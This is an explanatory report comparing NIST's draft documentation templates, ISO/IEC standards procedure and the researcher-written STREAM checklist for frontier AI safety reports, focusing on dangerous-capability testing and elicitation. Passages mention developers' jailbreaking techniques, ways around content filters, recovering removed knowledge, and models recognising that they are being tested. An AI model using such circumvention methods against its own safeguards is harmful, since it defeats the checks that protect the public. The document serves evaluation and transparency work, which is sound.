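# Standards-Body Guidance and Researcher Proposals for Frontier AI Safety Reports: How They Differ and Why

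## Safety reports and the bodies that say what they should contain

A frontier safety report is published by a developer with a highly capable AI model. It describes the tests the developer ran, the risks they indicated and the safeguards the developer added, and it normally gives some explanation of why the developer released the model. Developers also call it a model report, a model card or a system card. There is no single agreed format. Standards bodies, industry associations and multistakeholder groups issue guidance on what such a report should contain, and researchers write their own checklists, templates and methods. The guidance and the researchers' proposals cover many of the same topics, but they differ in how precisely they specify what a developer has to report.

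### Who reads the reports, and why

Much of a typical report concerns dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a researcher proposal for reporting tests of such capabilities, says that developers cite the results to support claims about how much risk a model poses. Such tests are also central to the companies' published safety policies, the voluntary commitments they gave the White House in 2023 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI has promised to publish its reasoning for each decision to release a model.

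Since the report comes out with the model, outside readers usually learn of the decision to release it after the company has made it, but they still have their own decisions to make. McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments need the evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little. Seeing a worrying trend in test results can give governments time to prepare defenses before a more capable model arrives. The stakes are higher when anyone can download a model's weights, because the developer often cannot undo the release. Independent researchers also use the reports to check the methods and, where they can, repeat the tests.

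All these readers depend on detail. For its report on o3, a 2025 model, OpenAI converted a published multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols into an open-ended one. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such a change can improve a test, but outsiders cannot follow it unless the developer documents it well. Some details cannot be published, because a full description of a weapons-related test could help an attacker. Developers also write these reports on tight commercial schedules, often with contributions from several internal teams and outside testers, which is a practical reason to agree on the contents beforehand.

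### NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, issues voluntary guidance. It publishes a draft, invites comments from anyone, and then decides the wording itself, so despite its name it is not a consensus standards organization.

In March 2025 NIST announced a project to write "zero drafts" for the formal standards system. It asks the public which topics to take up, releases a concept paper, writes a first draft, revises it after further comments and submits the result to a standards organization. The project was prompted by complaints that formal standardization is too slow for AI and leaves out many kinds of people whose knowledge it needs. One of the first two topics is the documentation of AI models and datasets. The draft on this topic, NIST AI 300-1, appeared in July 2026, and NIST took comments until September 16. Amironesei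 and Dunietz (2026) write in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* that NIST will publish a final version and submit it to the US committee that deals with international AI standards. After that, NIST does not expect to maintain the text and will be "just one voice among many" in the committees that do.

After an executive order of September 29, 2026 (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), NIST began writing "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI", and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) became CAISSI. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also works on guidelines and helps industry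 develop voluntary standards. In November, ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the center had no permanent leader, that its staff were reporting to the White House and that it had stopped publishing its research. However, NIST's news list includes a CAISSI draft on measuring "uplift", roughly how much a model helps a person do something, which is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

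### ISO/IEC, SC 42 and INCITS/AI

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish voluntary international standards. Their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, has a subcommittee for AI called SC 42, which dates from 2017 and first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). SC 42's voting members are national standards bodies, not companies or individual experts. Its working group leaders have come from countries including Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China.

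The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is the US member of ISO and takes part in its technical work through US advisory groups. The group for SC 42 is INCITS/AI, a committee of the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the committee's participants as of April 2024. They include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, John Deere, Visa, Kaiser Permanente, Lockheed Martin, several federal agencies (NIST among them), two universities and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit. In May 2024, INCITS's *AI* page listed a vice chair from Google and an international representative from Microsoft. Most of the organizations that shape the US position therefore use AI or build on it, and only a few train frontier models.

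A proposal that reaches SC 42 goes through the stages in the table, which follow the procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026). "Participating members" are the national bodies that have committed to active work in the committee.

| Stage | What happens | Default period | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on starting the project | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of those voting approve, and at least four or five members (depending on the committee's size) nominate experts |
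| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a working draft | Varies by project | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee | National bodies comment on a committee draft | 8 weeks for each draft | Consensus of the participating members, as the chair judges it |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favor, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
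| Approval | All national bodies vote on a final text | 6 weeks | The same two thresholds |

A text that goes through every stage once spends 38 weeks out for votes or comments, not counting time for writing and rewriting. The committee also has to respond to every comment it receives. It can sometimes skip a stage, such as the approval vote if the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes.

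The voting thresholds are strict enough that a draft can fail with 73 percent support. If 30 participating members vote and nobody else does, eight votes against will defeat the draft, even though the other 22 members support it. Abstentions do not count, and neither does a vote against an enquiry or final draft without technical comments.

### What consensus means

ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on a point of substance from any major group with a stake in the matter. The process must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus need not imply unanimity, so the term has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech, where it can mean that everyone agrees. The entry *consensus* (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, has the same definition.

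Under the ISO/IEC rules, opposition counts as sustained only if the objector represents an important part of the interests concerned, voices the objection in a meeting that keeps minutes, and maintains it. The committee's leadership decides case by case whether an objection meets these conditions. The leaders must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but it is explicitly not a veto. If they fail to resolve it, they may record it and carry on, and the objector may appeal. If the chair still doubts that a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote of the participating members can settle the matter.

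If a project cannot get enough support, ISO/IEC can still publish it as a Technical Specification, a lesser kind of document for subjects that are still developing or on which agreement is not yet possible.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI

Two other organizations issue guidance outside this system. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of companies that develop frontier models. Its publications deal directly with dangerous capabilities, and McCaslin and colleagues draw on its taxonomy of tests for biological risk and its work on capability thresholds. The Partnership on AI's members include companies, universities and civil society groups. ISO/IEC's voting rules do not govern what either body publishes under its own name, so these texts have not been through the ballots in the table, even if members widely agree with them.

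ISO also lists the Partnership as a liaison organization of SC 42, alongside MLCommons (a consortium that builds AI benchmarks), Consumers International and the European Commission. Liaisons of this class may nominate experts to working groups, but only national bodies vote on drafts.

### "Shall", "should" and "may"

Documents in the ISO/IEC style use three words with fixed meanings, and NIST AI 300-1 follows the same convention because NIST intends to submit it to the ISO/IEC standards process.

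"Shall" marks a requirement. In the drafting rules of ISO/IEC, a requirement conveys criteria that a reader can verify objectively, and it allows no deviation from anyone who claims to conform. "Should" marks a recommendation, which is advice. "May" marks a permission. (A fourth word, "can", only states that something is possible.)

Conformity means meeting every requirement, whether or not one follows the recommendations. Suppose a rule says that a report "shall" state the number of test questions and "should" explain how the testers chose them. A report that gives the number but no explanation conforms fully. Two documents can therefore mention the same item when only one requires it, so it helps to compare their verbs before their topics.

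The drafting rules also forbid vague phrases such as "sufficiently strong" in requirements, because readers will disagree about whether something meets them. A committee should write a requirement only if it can say how someone would verify compliance.

An ISO/IEC document is not binding by itself, though a law or contract can make it binding by referring to it. Otherwise, a "shall" in the document applies only to people who choose to claim conformity. Amironesei and Dunietz likewise state that "shall" in the NIST draft carries no regulatory intent.

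The term "profile" also comes from this tradition. In the NIST draft, a profile adds fields to a general template, or makes optional fields required, for a particular context. ISO/IEC defines it slightly differently, as a named combination of options that serves a particular function. Under either definition, a profile can make a general document stricter for one group of users without changing it for everyone else.

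### Researcher proposals

A researcher proposal is a reporting checklist, template or method whose named authors decide the final wording. Earlier examples include model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, and the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials, which medical researchers have long had.

STREAM, for example, has eight authors, including staff from Stanford University, the policy institute GovAI, and METR and SecureBio, which test AI models for dangerous capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and frontier AI companies. These experts could argue against an item but had no vote, so the authors could keep it and publish anyway. The authors call the result "version 1" and intend to update it as testing practice develops, which requires only their own agreement.

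STREAM also calls itself a "standard", in the sense scientists use when they speak of reporting standards. This can confuse readers, because ISO/IEC defines a standard as a document that rests on consensus and has the approval of a recognized body. STREAM has neither, and does not claim to.

### Three terms from testing and safety engineering

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A model may score low because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not try hard enough to find it.

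A confidence interval is a range that testers compute from their results by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated tests, often 95 percent. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, the usual approximation gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 61 to 79 percent.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It differs from a safety report, which can list many test results without arguing that the model is safe.

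### How to compare the texts

The texts differ in specificity, risk scope and enforceability. Specificity is how precisely a text defines what a developer must report, so that two readers would agree on whether a given report complies. Risk scope is the range of harms, models and system parts that a text covers. A document on all AI models has a wider scope in one respect than a document on biological misuse, but may contain little about that harm. Enforceability depends on whether anyone can check compliance and impose a consequence if a developer fails to comply. These properties can vary independently, so a law may enforce a vague duty while a very specific checklist is unenforceable.

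Standards-body guidance and researcher proposals overlap, and who controls the final wording distinguishes them better than who publishes them, who advises on them or whether they name authors. NIST publishes research as well as guidance, including NIST AI 800-3, a 2026 paper on the statistics of evaluating language models. Company staff advised on STREAM, and some of the same companies sit on INCITS/AI. NIST AI 300-1 names two authors on its title page. STREAM's authors control its final wording, while NIST controls the wording of NIST AI 300-1 only until SC 42 accepts the project, after which the national bodies can change any line of it.

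## How specific the texts are when read side by side

NIST AI 300-1 and STREAM both contain a template for developers to fill in and rules for deciding whether the result complies, so a reader can compare them item by item. STREAM's first version dates from August 2025, and the NIST draft is almost a year newer. The NIST draft could still change. On its project page, updated on July 30, NIST described the revision due after the comment period as "possibly final".

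### The NIST base template

Amironesei and Dunietz provide one template for datasets and another for models. The model template has eight top-level fields, each required, recommended or optional. The draft also includes a default profile, which adds detail and raises some designations.

| Field | Contents | Base template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Which model the document describes | Required | Required |
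| Intended use | What the developer designed the model for | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | License and other terms | Optional | Required if outsiders can use the model under specific terms, otherwise recommended |
| Design | Architecture and technical assumptions | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | Training methods and data | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Evidence of the model's quality and fitness for use | Optional | Recommended |
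| Maintenance and monitoring | Who looks after the model once it is out, and how | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | The developer's policies and practices | Recommended | Recommended |

The one required field must let a reader tell which model the document describes. A page with only the model's exact name and version would normally meet this requirement, and so conform to the base template without any test results.

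Two further rules apply to anything else the developer chooses to include. If the document contains information that matches a field, it must include that field and put the information, or a reference to it, there. A field must not contain irrelevant information. A developer that publishes a test result must therefore list it under Evaluation, but is not required to publish one. These rules would make it easier to search or compare many model documents, but they do little to help a reader understand how a test worked.

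The amount the base template leaves to the developer is a bigger gap than any vagueness in its wording. Two readers would nearly always agree on whether a document conforms to the template, because there is so little to check. The draft's vague passages, such as the advice that documents should be "as extensive and detailed as needed for the purpose", are recommendations.

NIST's draft applies to any type of AI model and to organizations of any size. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that they designed the templates for maximum flexibility because they expect people to use them in every context. The same eight fields have to suit both a chatbot and a program that sorts photographs of galaxies. An earlier version, NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), asked reviewers which parts of the templates should be required, recommended or informative.

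### The default profile

The draft comes closest to describing a safety report in its default profile, which divides the eight fields into subfields. Under Evaluation, the profile recommends that the developer describe its methods (including which are automated and which rely on people), test datasets, metrics, and results. It also recommends reporting any limitations found in testing that users might not notice. Information on third-party evaluation, robustness under adversarial conditions, and the reliability of the results (including confidence intervals) is optional.

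The profile has a subfield for risk, "risk and impact analyses". It recommends filling this in if someone has already publicly documented negative impacts and traced them to this model or similar ones, and otherwise makes it optional. That condition is a poor fit for frontier models, which are tested for dangerous capabilities largely to find problems before anyone gets hurt. For datasets, the analysis is required under the same condition, and Amironesei and Dunietz give no reason for the difference.

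The only parts of the model profile required in all cases are the identifying information, a brief description of the model, and an identifier for the version of the document. Others are required under certain conditions. For example, a developer must give the model's planned retirement date if it has set one. Only one subfield within Evaluation can become required. A developer that reports results separately for more than one task must identify the task for each set of results.

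Amironesei and Dunietz state that a report can leave a recommended field empty, or omit it, and still conform to the profile, because conformity depends only on requirements. The developer does not have to explain the gap. It could omit Evaluation and truthfully claim that its document conforms to the default profile. Amironesei and Dunietz add in a footnote that a certification scheme can turn a recommendation into a requirement, but someone would first have to set one up.

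### STREAM's criteria

STREAM is much narrower. Its 28 criteria apply to benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test a model's chemical and biological capabilities. It offers only preliminary advice on uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help.

The criteria fall into six groups. For the three that concern the threat, the developer has to describe the capability the test measures, the kind of person who might misuse it, and the kind of agent involved, such as a known virus. The developer also has to state how strong the evidence from the test could be and provide a sample question with an answer.

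Nine criteria deal with how the developer built and graded the test, including the number of questions, the format of the answers, and who wrote and checked the answer key. Six of the nine apply only to tests with open-ended answers, with three for human graders and three for automated ones.

The three elicitation criteria cover the model version tested, the safeguards active during testing, and the methods used to bring out the model's full ability. Three performance criteria cover the scores, their statistical uncertainty, and the results under other testing conditions. Another five cover the baseline against which the scores are compared. If people also took the test, the developer must describe them, their scores, and the conditions they worked under. Otherwise, it must explain why nobody did and offer another comparison.

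The last five criteria concern how the developer interprets the results. The developer has to state what it concluded about the model's risk, what it did as a result, and what evidence would have changed its conclusion. It must also predict how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months. Finally, it must report how long its safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements or uncertainties about them. A developer could run an excellent test and still lose points for not disclosing that its team had little time to consider the results.

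No ordinary test is subject to all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. Twenty apply to a multiple-choice test with a human baseline, and 23 apply if the answers are instead open-ended and people grade them.

### How the scoring works

For each criterion, McCaslin and colleagues list minimum details and further details for full credit. A report that includes all the minimum details gets half a point, and one that also includes all or most of the further details gets a full point. A report missing any of the minimum details gets zero, even if it includes further details.

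The grader repeats this for every test in the chemical and biological part of the report, except that the five criteria on interpretation can apply once to all the tests together. A report on ten multiple-choice tests with human baselines would therefore receive 155 grades, 15 for each test and five for the report as a whole. Only information in the report itself counts, so if a benchmark's creators published scores for human experts, the developer has to repeat them in the report to get credit.

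McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. They give half points to recognize incomplete efforts.

They also tried to make the grading consistent. They avoided broad criteria, such as whether a report describes how the developer made the test, and preferred narrower ones, such as whether it states the question writers' experience in the field. The ISO/IEC drafting rules similarly forbid requirements that nobody can verify. Five people then used a nearly finished version to grade two recent model reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response. They do not publish how often the five graders agreed, so it is hard to know how well this worked.

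Graders could still disagree about what counts as "all or most". Several items apply only "where applicable", and the authors concede that outsiders will often be unable to tell when a developer should have reported one. The expanded checklist at the end of the paper includes, among its details for full credit, whether the developer checked if the benchmark's questions had leaked into the model's training data, but the main description of the same criterion does not mention this. Two careful graders could therefore reach different scores if they worked from different pages.

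A STREAM score measures how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a developer can earn full credit for disclosing something it failed to do. For example, if a developer used an AI model to grade open-ended answers and never compared the grades with those of human experts, it can get the full point for that criterion by admitting this and briefly explaining why. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report on a badly flawed test could comply in full, and they warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. Scoring only the reporting seems reasonable, since outsiders can criticize a flaw only if they can see it. But readers who don't know the standard's limits may mistake a high score on a report about dangerous capabilities for a safety rating.

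### One sentence about a virology test

An invented example shows how much the texts differ in specificity. Suppose a safety report's only sentence about a test is "On a 100-question virology benchmark the model scored 55%, below our 60% threshold." The report omits that the test is multiple choice, that the developer ran all 100 questions, and that a group of virologists also took it.

The NIST base template doesn't require the developer to add anything to the sentence. The developer has to put the result under Evaluation and make clear which model the document describes. The document would still conform if the developer deleted the sentence.

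The default profile adds a few requirements about the model and the document, such as a brief description and, where they apply, license terms, but it requires nothing more about the virology test. The recommended subfields also suit the result poorly. The one for metrics and results covers how effective the model is for its intended use, which presumably does not include helping people make viruses. The result fits better under risk and impact analyses, which the developer may leave empty.

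STREAM would require far more detail, and the table lists some of what is missing. "Minimum" means that the developer needs the detail to get even half a point for the criterion. "Not specified" means that the NIST profile has no specific field for the detail, although a developer could volunteer it in a more general one.

| Missing from the sentence | NIST default profile | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
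| Who might misuse the model, and with what kind of agent | Not specified | Minimum |
| Whether the test can give strong evidence that the model lacks the ability | Not specified | Minimum |
| Why the threshold is 60%, and when the developer set it | Not specified | Full credit |
| A sample question and answer | Not specified | Minimum |
| The format of the questions | Not specified | Minimum |
| Whether the tested version is the one the developer released | Not specified | Minimum |
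| The statistical uncertainty of the score | Optional | Minimum |
| The number of times the developer ran the test | Not specified | Full credit |
| The virologists' number, qualifications and scores | Not specified | Minimum |
| The developer's conclusion about risk | Recommended if the public already knows of harm from this model or a similar one, otherwise optional | Minimum |
| What results would have led to a higher risk rating | Not specified | Minimum |

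A strict grader would give the sentence two points out of 20, one for the number of questions and one for the score. The 60% threshold would earn nothing because it is on the full-credit list for its criterion, and the sentence lacks that criterion's minimum requirement, a statement about how strong the evidence could be. A more generous grader might read "below our threshold" as such a statement and award half a point.

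Without the missing explanation, a reader of the invented sentence cannot tell whether 55% is reassuring, because scores below and above a threshold can differ in how strong they are as evidence. McCaslin and colleagues' sample text also uses 60%, which is the score of people with an undergraduate education in science or engineering. A model that scores lower than they do on multiple-choice questions is unlikely to be much help with the harder job of troubleshooting real experiments, so a low score is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level ability. A score above 60% would be only weak evidence that the model has that ability, and more tests would be needed.

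To improve its grade, the developer might write something like this:

> The questions are multiple choice and concern failed virology experiments. We use the test because we worry that people with little training could use the model to make a known virus. A score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model cannot give them expert help. Before testing, we chose that figure because it is the average score of first-year laboratory staff. We tested a copy of the released model without its safeguards. Twelve virologists with doctorates averaged 71%. We rated the risk as moderate and added monitoring before release. Scores above 60% on both this test and our wet-lab planning test would have led to a higher rating.

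That is roughly 100 words, and it still lacks a sample question, the origin of the answer key, the prompts, any measure of uncertainty and several other items. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own sample answers, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. Their three-page template also separates details a developer can give once from those it has to repeat for each test. This keeps the work manageable for one benchmark. A developer reporting ten would still have a lot to write, though it should already know most of the answers if it ran the tests carefully.

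### Other texts on the same scale

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies and procedures an organization uses to run its AI work. It requires the organization to keep "documented information", including records of its risk assessments. These records are mainly for the organization and its auditors, and their extent can vary with the organization's size and the complexity of its work.

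Two other texts cover the conditions under which a test is run. Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed Audit Cards in 2025. According to McCaslin and colleagues, these report the context of an evaluation, such as the testers' computing resources and access to data, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for third-party evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that test other companies' models.

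| Text | Main subject | What it would add to the virology sentence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organization's management of AI | Nothing in public; internal records of the risk assessment |
| NIST AI 300-1, base template | Public documents on any AI model | The identity of the model |
| NIST AI 300-1, default profile | The same, in more detail | A description of the model, plus advice to describe methods, data and results |
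| AEF-1 | Tests by third parties | Nothing if the developer ran the test itself; otherwise, the conditions under which the evaluator worked |
| Audit Cards | The context of an evaluation | The testers' resources and any independent review |
| STREAM | Reports on chemical and biological benchmarks | Most of the 20 criteria that apply |

The order is only approximate. Audit Cards and AEF-1 can be quite specific about who ran a test and what access they had. STREAM covers these details less fully, so a developer that used all three would not just be repeating the same information.

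### Profiles as an answer to the charge of vagueness

A good defense of the NIST draft's light requirements is that the base template is only a foundation. Under the rules that Amironesei and Dunietz propose, any interested party can build a stricter profile on it. A profile can cover a field of application, a type of model, a level of risk or a region with its own policies. It can add fields, make fields required and set rules for their contents, but it cannot weaken the base template's requirements.

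Someone could therefore write a profile for frontier models that includes much of STREAM. The profile would make Evaluation required whenever a developer tests for dangerous capabilities, and would add required subfields for the threat, the threshold and the date the developer set it, the version tested, the uncertainty of the score and the human baseline. A new top-level field could hold the reasons for releasing the model. Under such a profile, a developer that published only the invented virology sentence could no longer claim conformity.

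Whoever writes the profile would have to decide how to handle STREAM's half points, because a document either conforms to a profile or does not. One option is to require the minimum details and recommend the full-credit details. A report that earned half a point on every criterion would then conform. Requiring both would be closer to what McCaslin and colleagues regard as sufficient, but fewer developers would probably adopt the profile.

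Secrecy should be less of an obstacle. STREAM lets a developer withhold sensitive details if it confirms in the report that it shared them with an independent party, which then provides a statement about them. A profile could copy this, since the NIST rules let a profile specify when a document should or must omit information. STREAM's requirement that everything be in one document might be harder to adopt, because the NIST template allows developers to fill a field with a reference to another document, and a profile may not contradict the template.

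NIST's July draft has no frontier profile, only two default profiles, one for datasets and one for models. NIST has invited organizations to try the templates and any other profiles they need, and to share what they learn. The draft does not require authors to register a profile or get it approved, so an outside group could write one without NIST knowing. Much of the content for a frontier profile is ready to use, since STREAM's expanded checklist already breaks each criterion into short, separately numbered items.

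The mechanism only partly answers the charge, because a general template can support specific requirements but the developer still chooses the profile. A developer that found a frontier profile too demanding could instead claim conformity to the base template, which requires only that it identify its model. Readers would at least know which one the developer had chosen, since any claim of conformity must state whether it refers to the base template or to a particular profile.

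## What the texts ask developers to report about elicitation

A report that gives a test's threshold and human baseline can still mislead if the testers elicited less capability from the model than a determined user would. A high score normally shows that the model can do the task under at least one set of conditions, but a low score may only show that the testers stopped too early. This matters because developers rely on low scores to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, treats a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as a claim about only one test configuration.

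### What changes a score

The version of the model matters because developers sometimes test an early copy, which may be less capable than the released one. Safeguards matter because a refusal can count as a wrong answer. Suppose that in the invented virology test, the model refused 20 of the 100 questions and answered 55 of the other 80 correctly. Its score is 55%, below the 60% threshold, but it was right on 69% of the questions it attempted. Someone who could get around the refusals might see accuracy closer to 69%. But removing safeguards doesn't always raise a score. McCaslin and colleagues point to two chemical and biological tests in which an OpenAI model did better with its safeguards than without them, possibly because the training that removes refusals also damages other abilities.

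Testers can also reword the prompt, ask the model to reason step by step, or connect it to a search engine and other tools through software called scaffolding. Davidson and colleagues (2023), whom McCaslin and colleagues cite, found that a single technique of this kind could raise a model's benchmark scores to levels comparable to those of much larger models. Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, can strengthen a skill or restore knowledge the developer tried to remove.

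Extra attempts help too. A model with a 30% chance of answering correctly on each of five independent tries has an 83% chance of getting at least one right, although this helps only someone who can recognize the right answer. Finally, testers usually limit how many tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) the model can use on a task.

### How much the token budget matters

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), all at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the effect of that cap in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models, released by Anthropic and OpenAI between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. In each run of a task, a model could submit up to 999 answers and use up to 5 million to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, which is ten to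 a thousand times the usual limit. In one condition the model received feedback after each submission on how well it had done, and in the other it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. The researchers ran every task five times in each condition and added data from two earlier sets of cybersecurity tests.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on the software benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, a budget of up to 5 million tokens improved performance by about 22%. On the medical benchmark, every model's performance leveled off within its usual budget.

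The token budget made a bigger difference in cybersecurity. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when models had at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete tasks that take a skilled human about 2 hours, with an 80% success rate. With 50 million tokens, that task length rose to about 14 hours. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which matters to governments that use safety reports to judge how long they have to prepare.

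None of these benchmarks covers chemical or biological weapons, where the effect could well be smaller. AISI found that extra tokens helped most when a model could check its own work, for instance by running code, and a model cannot quickly check its advice about a virology experiment. But newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did, so a cap that made little difference in 2025 may make a bigger difference now.

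McFadyen and colleagues conclude that testers should report capability as a curve over a range of budgets, state their other choices, and compare model generations at matched budgets. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, readers can infer that the model could probably do better.

### What STREAM and the Paskov checklist ask for

One of STREAM's three criteria on elicitation covers the model version. At minimum, the developer must identify the versions it tested and say whether any was identical to the released model and whether they had the released model's full safeguards. If none was identical, full credit also requires an estimate of how their abilities differ from the released model's.

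To meet the minimum on safeguards, a developer has to name those active during the test and state whether the testers tried to get around them. For full credit, it also has to describe how hard the testers tried, or explain why they didn't, and disclose any effect of refusals. A report on the virology test could therefore earn half a point without mentioning the 20 refusals.

For the remaining methods, the minimum is a brief account of the prompts, how the testers sampled answers, the tools, the scaffolding and any fine-tuning. Full credit requires much more detail, including the fine-tuning data, the prompt design process and, if possible, some examples. It also requires the limits on time or tokens. Given AISI's results, the token limit seems to belong in the minimum, since stating it takes only a few words.

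McCaslin and colleagues use an imaginary developer to illustrate reporting they consider exemplary, which goes beyond what they require. The developer tested a near-final version of the model without safeguards and the final version with them. An internal team spent 240 person-hours developing 47 jailbreaking techniques, 39 ways around the content filters, and 3 ways to recover knowledge that the developer had tried to remove. Six researchers worked on elicitation for eight weeks. They gave the model scientific databases and calculators, told it to act as a senior scientist, and split complicated protocols into a series of questions. They let it use up to 16,384 tokens per response, twice the normal limit, and kept the highest-scoring of five responses to each question. If the first attempts scored badly, they generated up to three more.

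That is enough detail for an outsider to identify flaws in the test. Picking the highest-scoring response requires an answer key, which an attacker wouldn't have, so the result may overstate the danger. The token limit may lead the test to understate it. Eight responses of 16,384 tokens come to about 131,000 tokens per question, whereas McFadyen and colleagues allowed 5 million in each run of a question from Humanity's Last Exam.

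STREAM also has a criterion on alternative testing conditions. In its sample table, an imaginary model scores 47.3% with standard elicitation, 52.6% with additional scaffolding, and 63.7% with that scaffolding, higher resource limits and the best of five answers. If the threshold were 60%, only the last result would cross it. However, a developer can get full credit for this criterion by stating that it ran no alternative tests and explaining why, so STREAM does not require the curve that AISI's researchers recommend.

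A 2025 checklist by Paskov, Byun and colleagues covers both running and reporting a rigorous capability test. As McCaslin and colleagues summarize it, testers should specify their prompting techniques and compute budgets, provide baseline scores, and pre-register their analysis (commit to it before seeing the results). Pre-registration is the main way the checklist goes beyond STREAM, under which developers report whether they set their thresholds in advance but get credit either way. Committing beforehand would make it harder for a developer to choose afterward which prompts or attempts to count.

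### NIST and the network of government institutes

The default profile in NIST AI 300-1 has evaluation subfields for methods, datasets, metrics and results, but none for elicitation. A developer could describe its prompts and token budget under methods, but the template has no reminder to do so. NIST knew that the evaluation part of the template needed work, since it asked reviewers in its 2025 outline how to incorporate information about testing and evaluation. It may have left elicitation out partly because it covers the topic, under the name "performance optimization", in NIST AI 800-2, a separate draft on running benchmark tests.

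*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, released in July 2026, gives more specific advice. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The members prepared it outside the ISO/IEC process, as best practice for third parties that run existing, automatically graded tests. It does not cover attacks on safeguards, uplift studies or tests of AI agents.

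The network advises evaluators to treat elicitation as an experiment by changing a prompt or setting, looking at the effect and trying again. They should do this on different questions from those that produce the final score. Otherwise they may end up with a prompt that happens to suit the scored questions, which would make the score too high. As a starting point, the network suggests 2 to 5 questions for exploration, 70 to 80 percent of the items for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent for the final evaluation.

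For a test of dangerous capabilities, that error is at least on the cautious side. The split is also a problem for small benchmarks. It would leave only 20 to 30 of the 100 virology questions for the final score, which would make the result much less precise. The network accepts that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more.

The network's advice on disclosure is mostly about what evaluators should record. They should document every change, the reason for it and its effect, including the settings they tried and discarded. This is more than STREAM asks for, and it would help a reader see whether the testers stopped while scores were still rising. The network gives much less advice on what evaluators should report. They should report the reasoning effort (a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers) alongside the results, as well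 as any remarks by the model suggesting that it recognized the test. The network says the records should let others judge whether the test was fair, but it does not specify whether this includes the public.

| Condition | STREAM | The network's document |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Minimum | Record |
| Safeguards | Minimum; effect of refusals for full credit | Document and justify; document jailbreaking methods and their effects |
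| Prompts | Brief description at minimum; design process for full credit | Document each change and its effect |
| Tools and scaffolding | Minimum | Mostly outside its scope |
| Number of attempts | Minimum | Document, including how the score combines them |
| Token budget | Full credit | Report reasoning effort; no specific advice on reporting a token limit |
| Fine-tuning | Minimum; training data for full credit | No specific advice |

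### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum would keep much of this information from the public, at least for biology. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025, sorts information by who should see it.

| Tier | Who sees it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, models tested, example tasks, main findings and limitations; full methods and results for public benchmarks |
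| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Fully specified threats, in-depth methods, detailed interpretation of results, and details of model enhancements |
| 3 | Those responsible for the model's safety, such as its developer and sometimes government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets |

The forum uses "model enhancements" to mean elicitation techniques such as scaffolding and fine-tuning. It recognizes that readers need details of these techniques to interpret a score and repeat a test. But it objects that the details could help someone misuse the model, or draw attention to a dangerous ability that few people had noticed.

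In a footnote, the Frontier Model Forum reports that many of the experts it consulted wanted developers to publish the enhancements, but that there was "not sufficient consensus" to put them in the public tier. The Forum's general rule is to share information more widely only when there is high confidence that this is safe, so the disagreement was enough to keep the details from the public. In the same footnote, the Forum does suggest that a developer could publish the hours it spent on elicitation, or general principles such as the use of tools.

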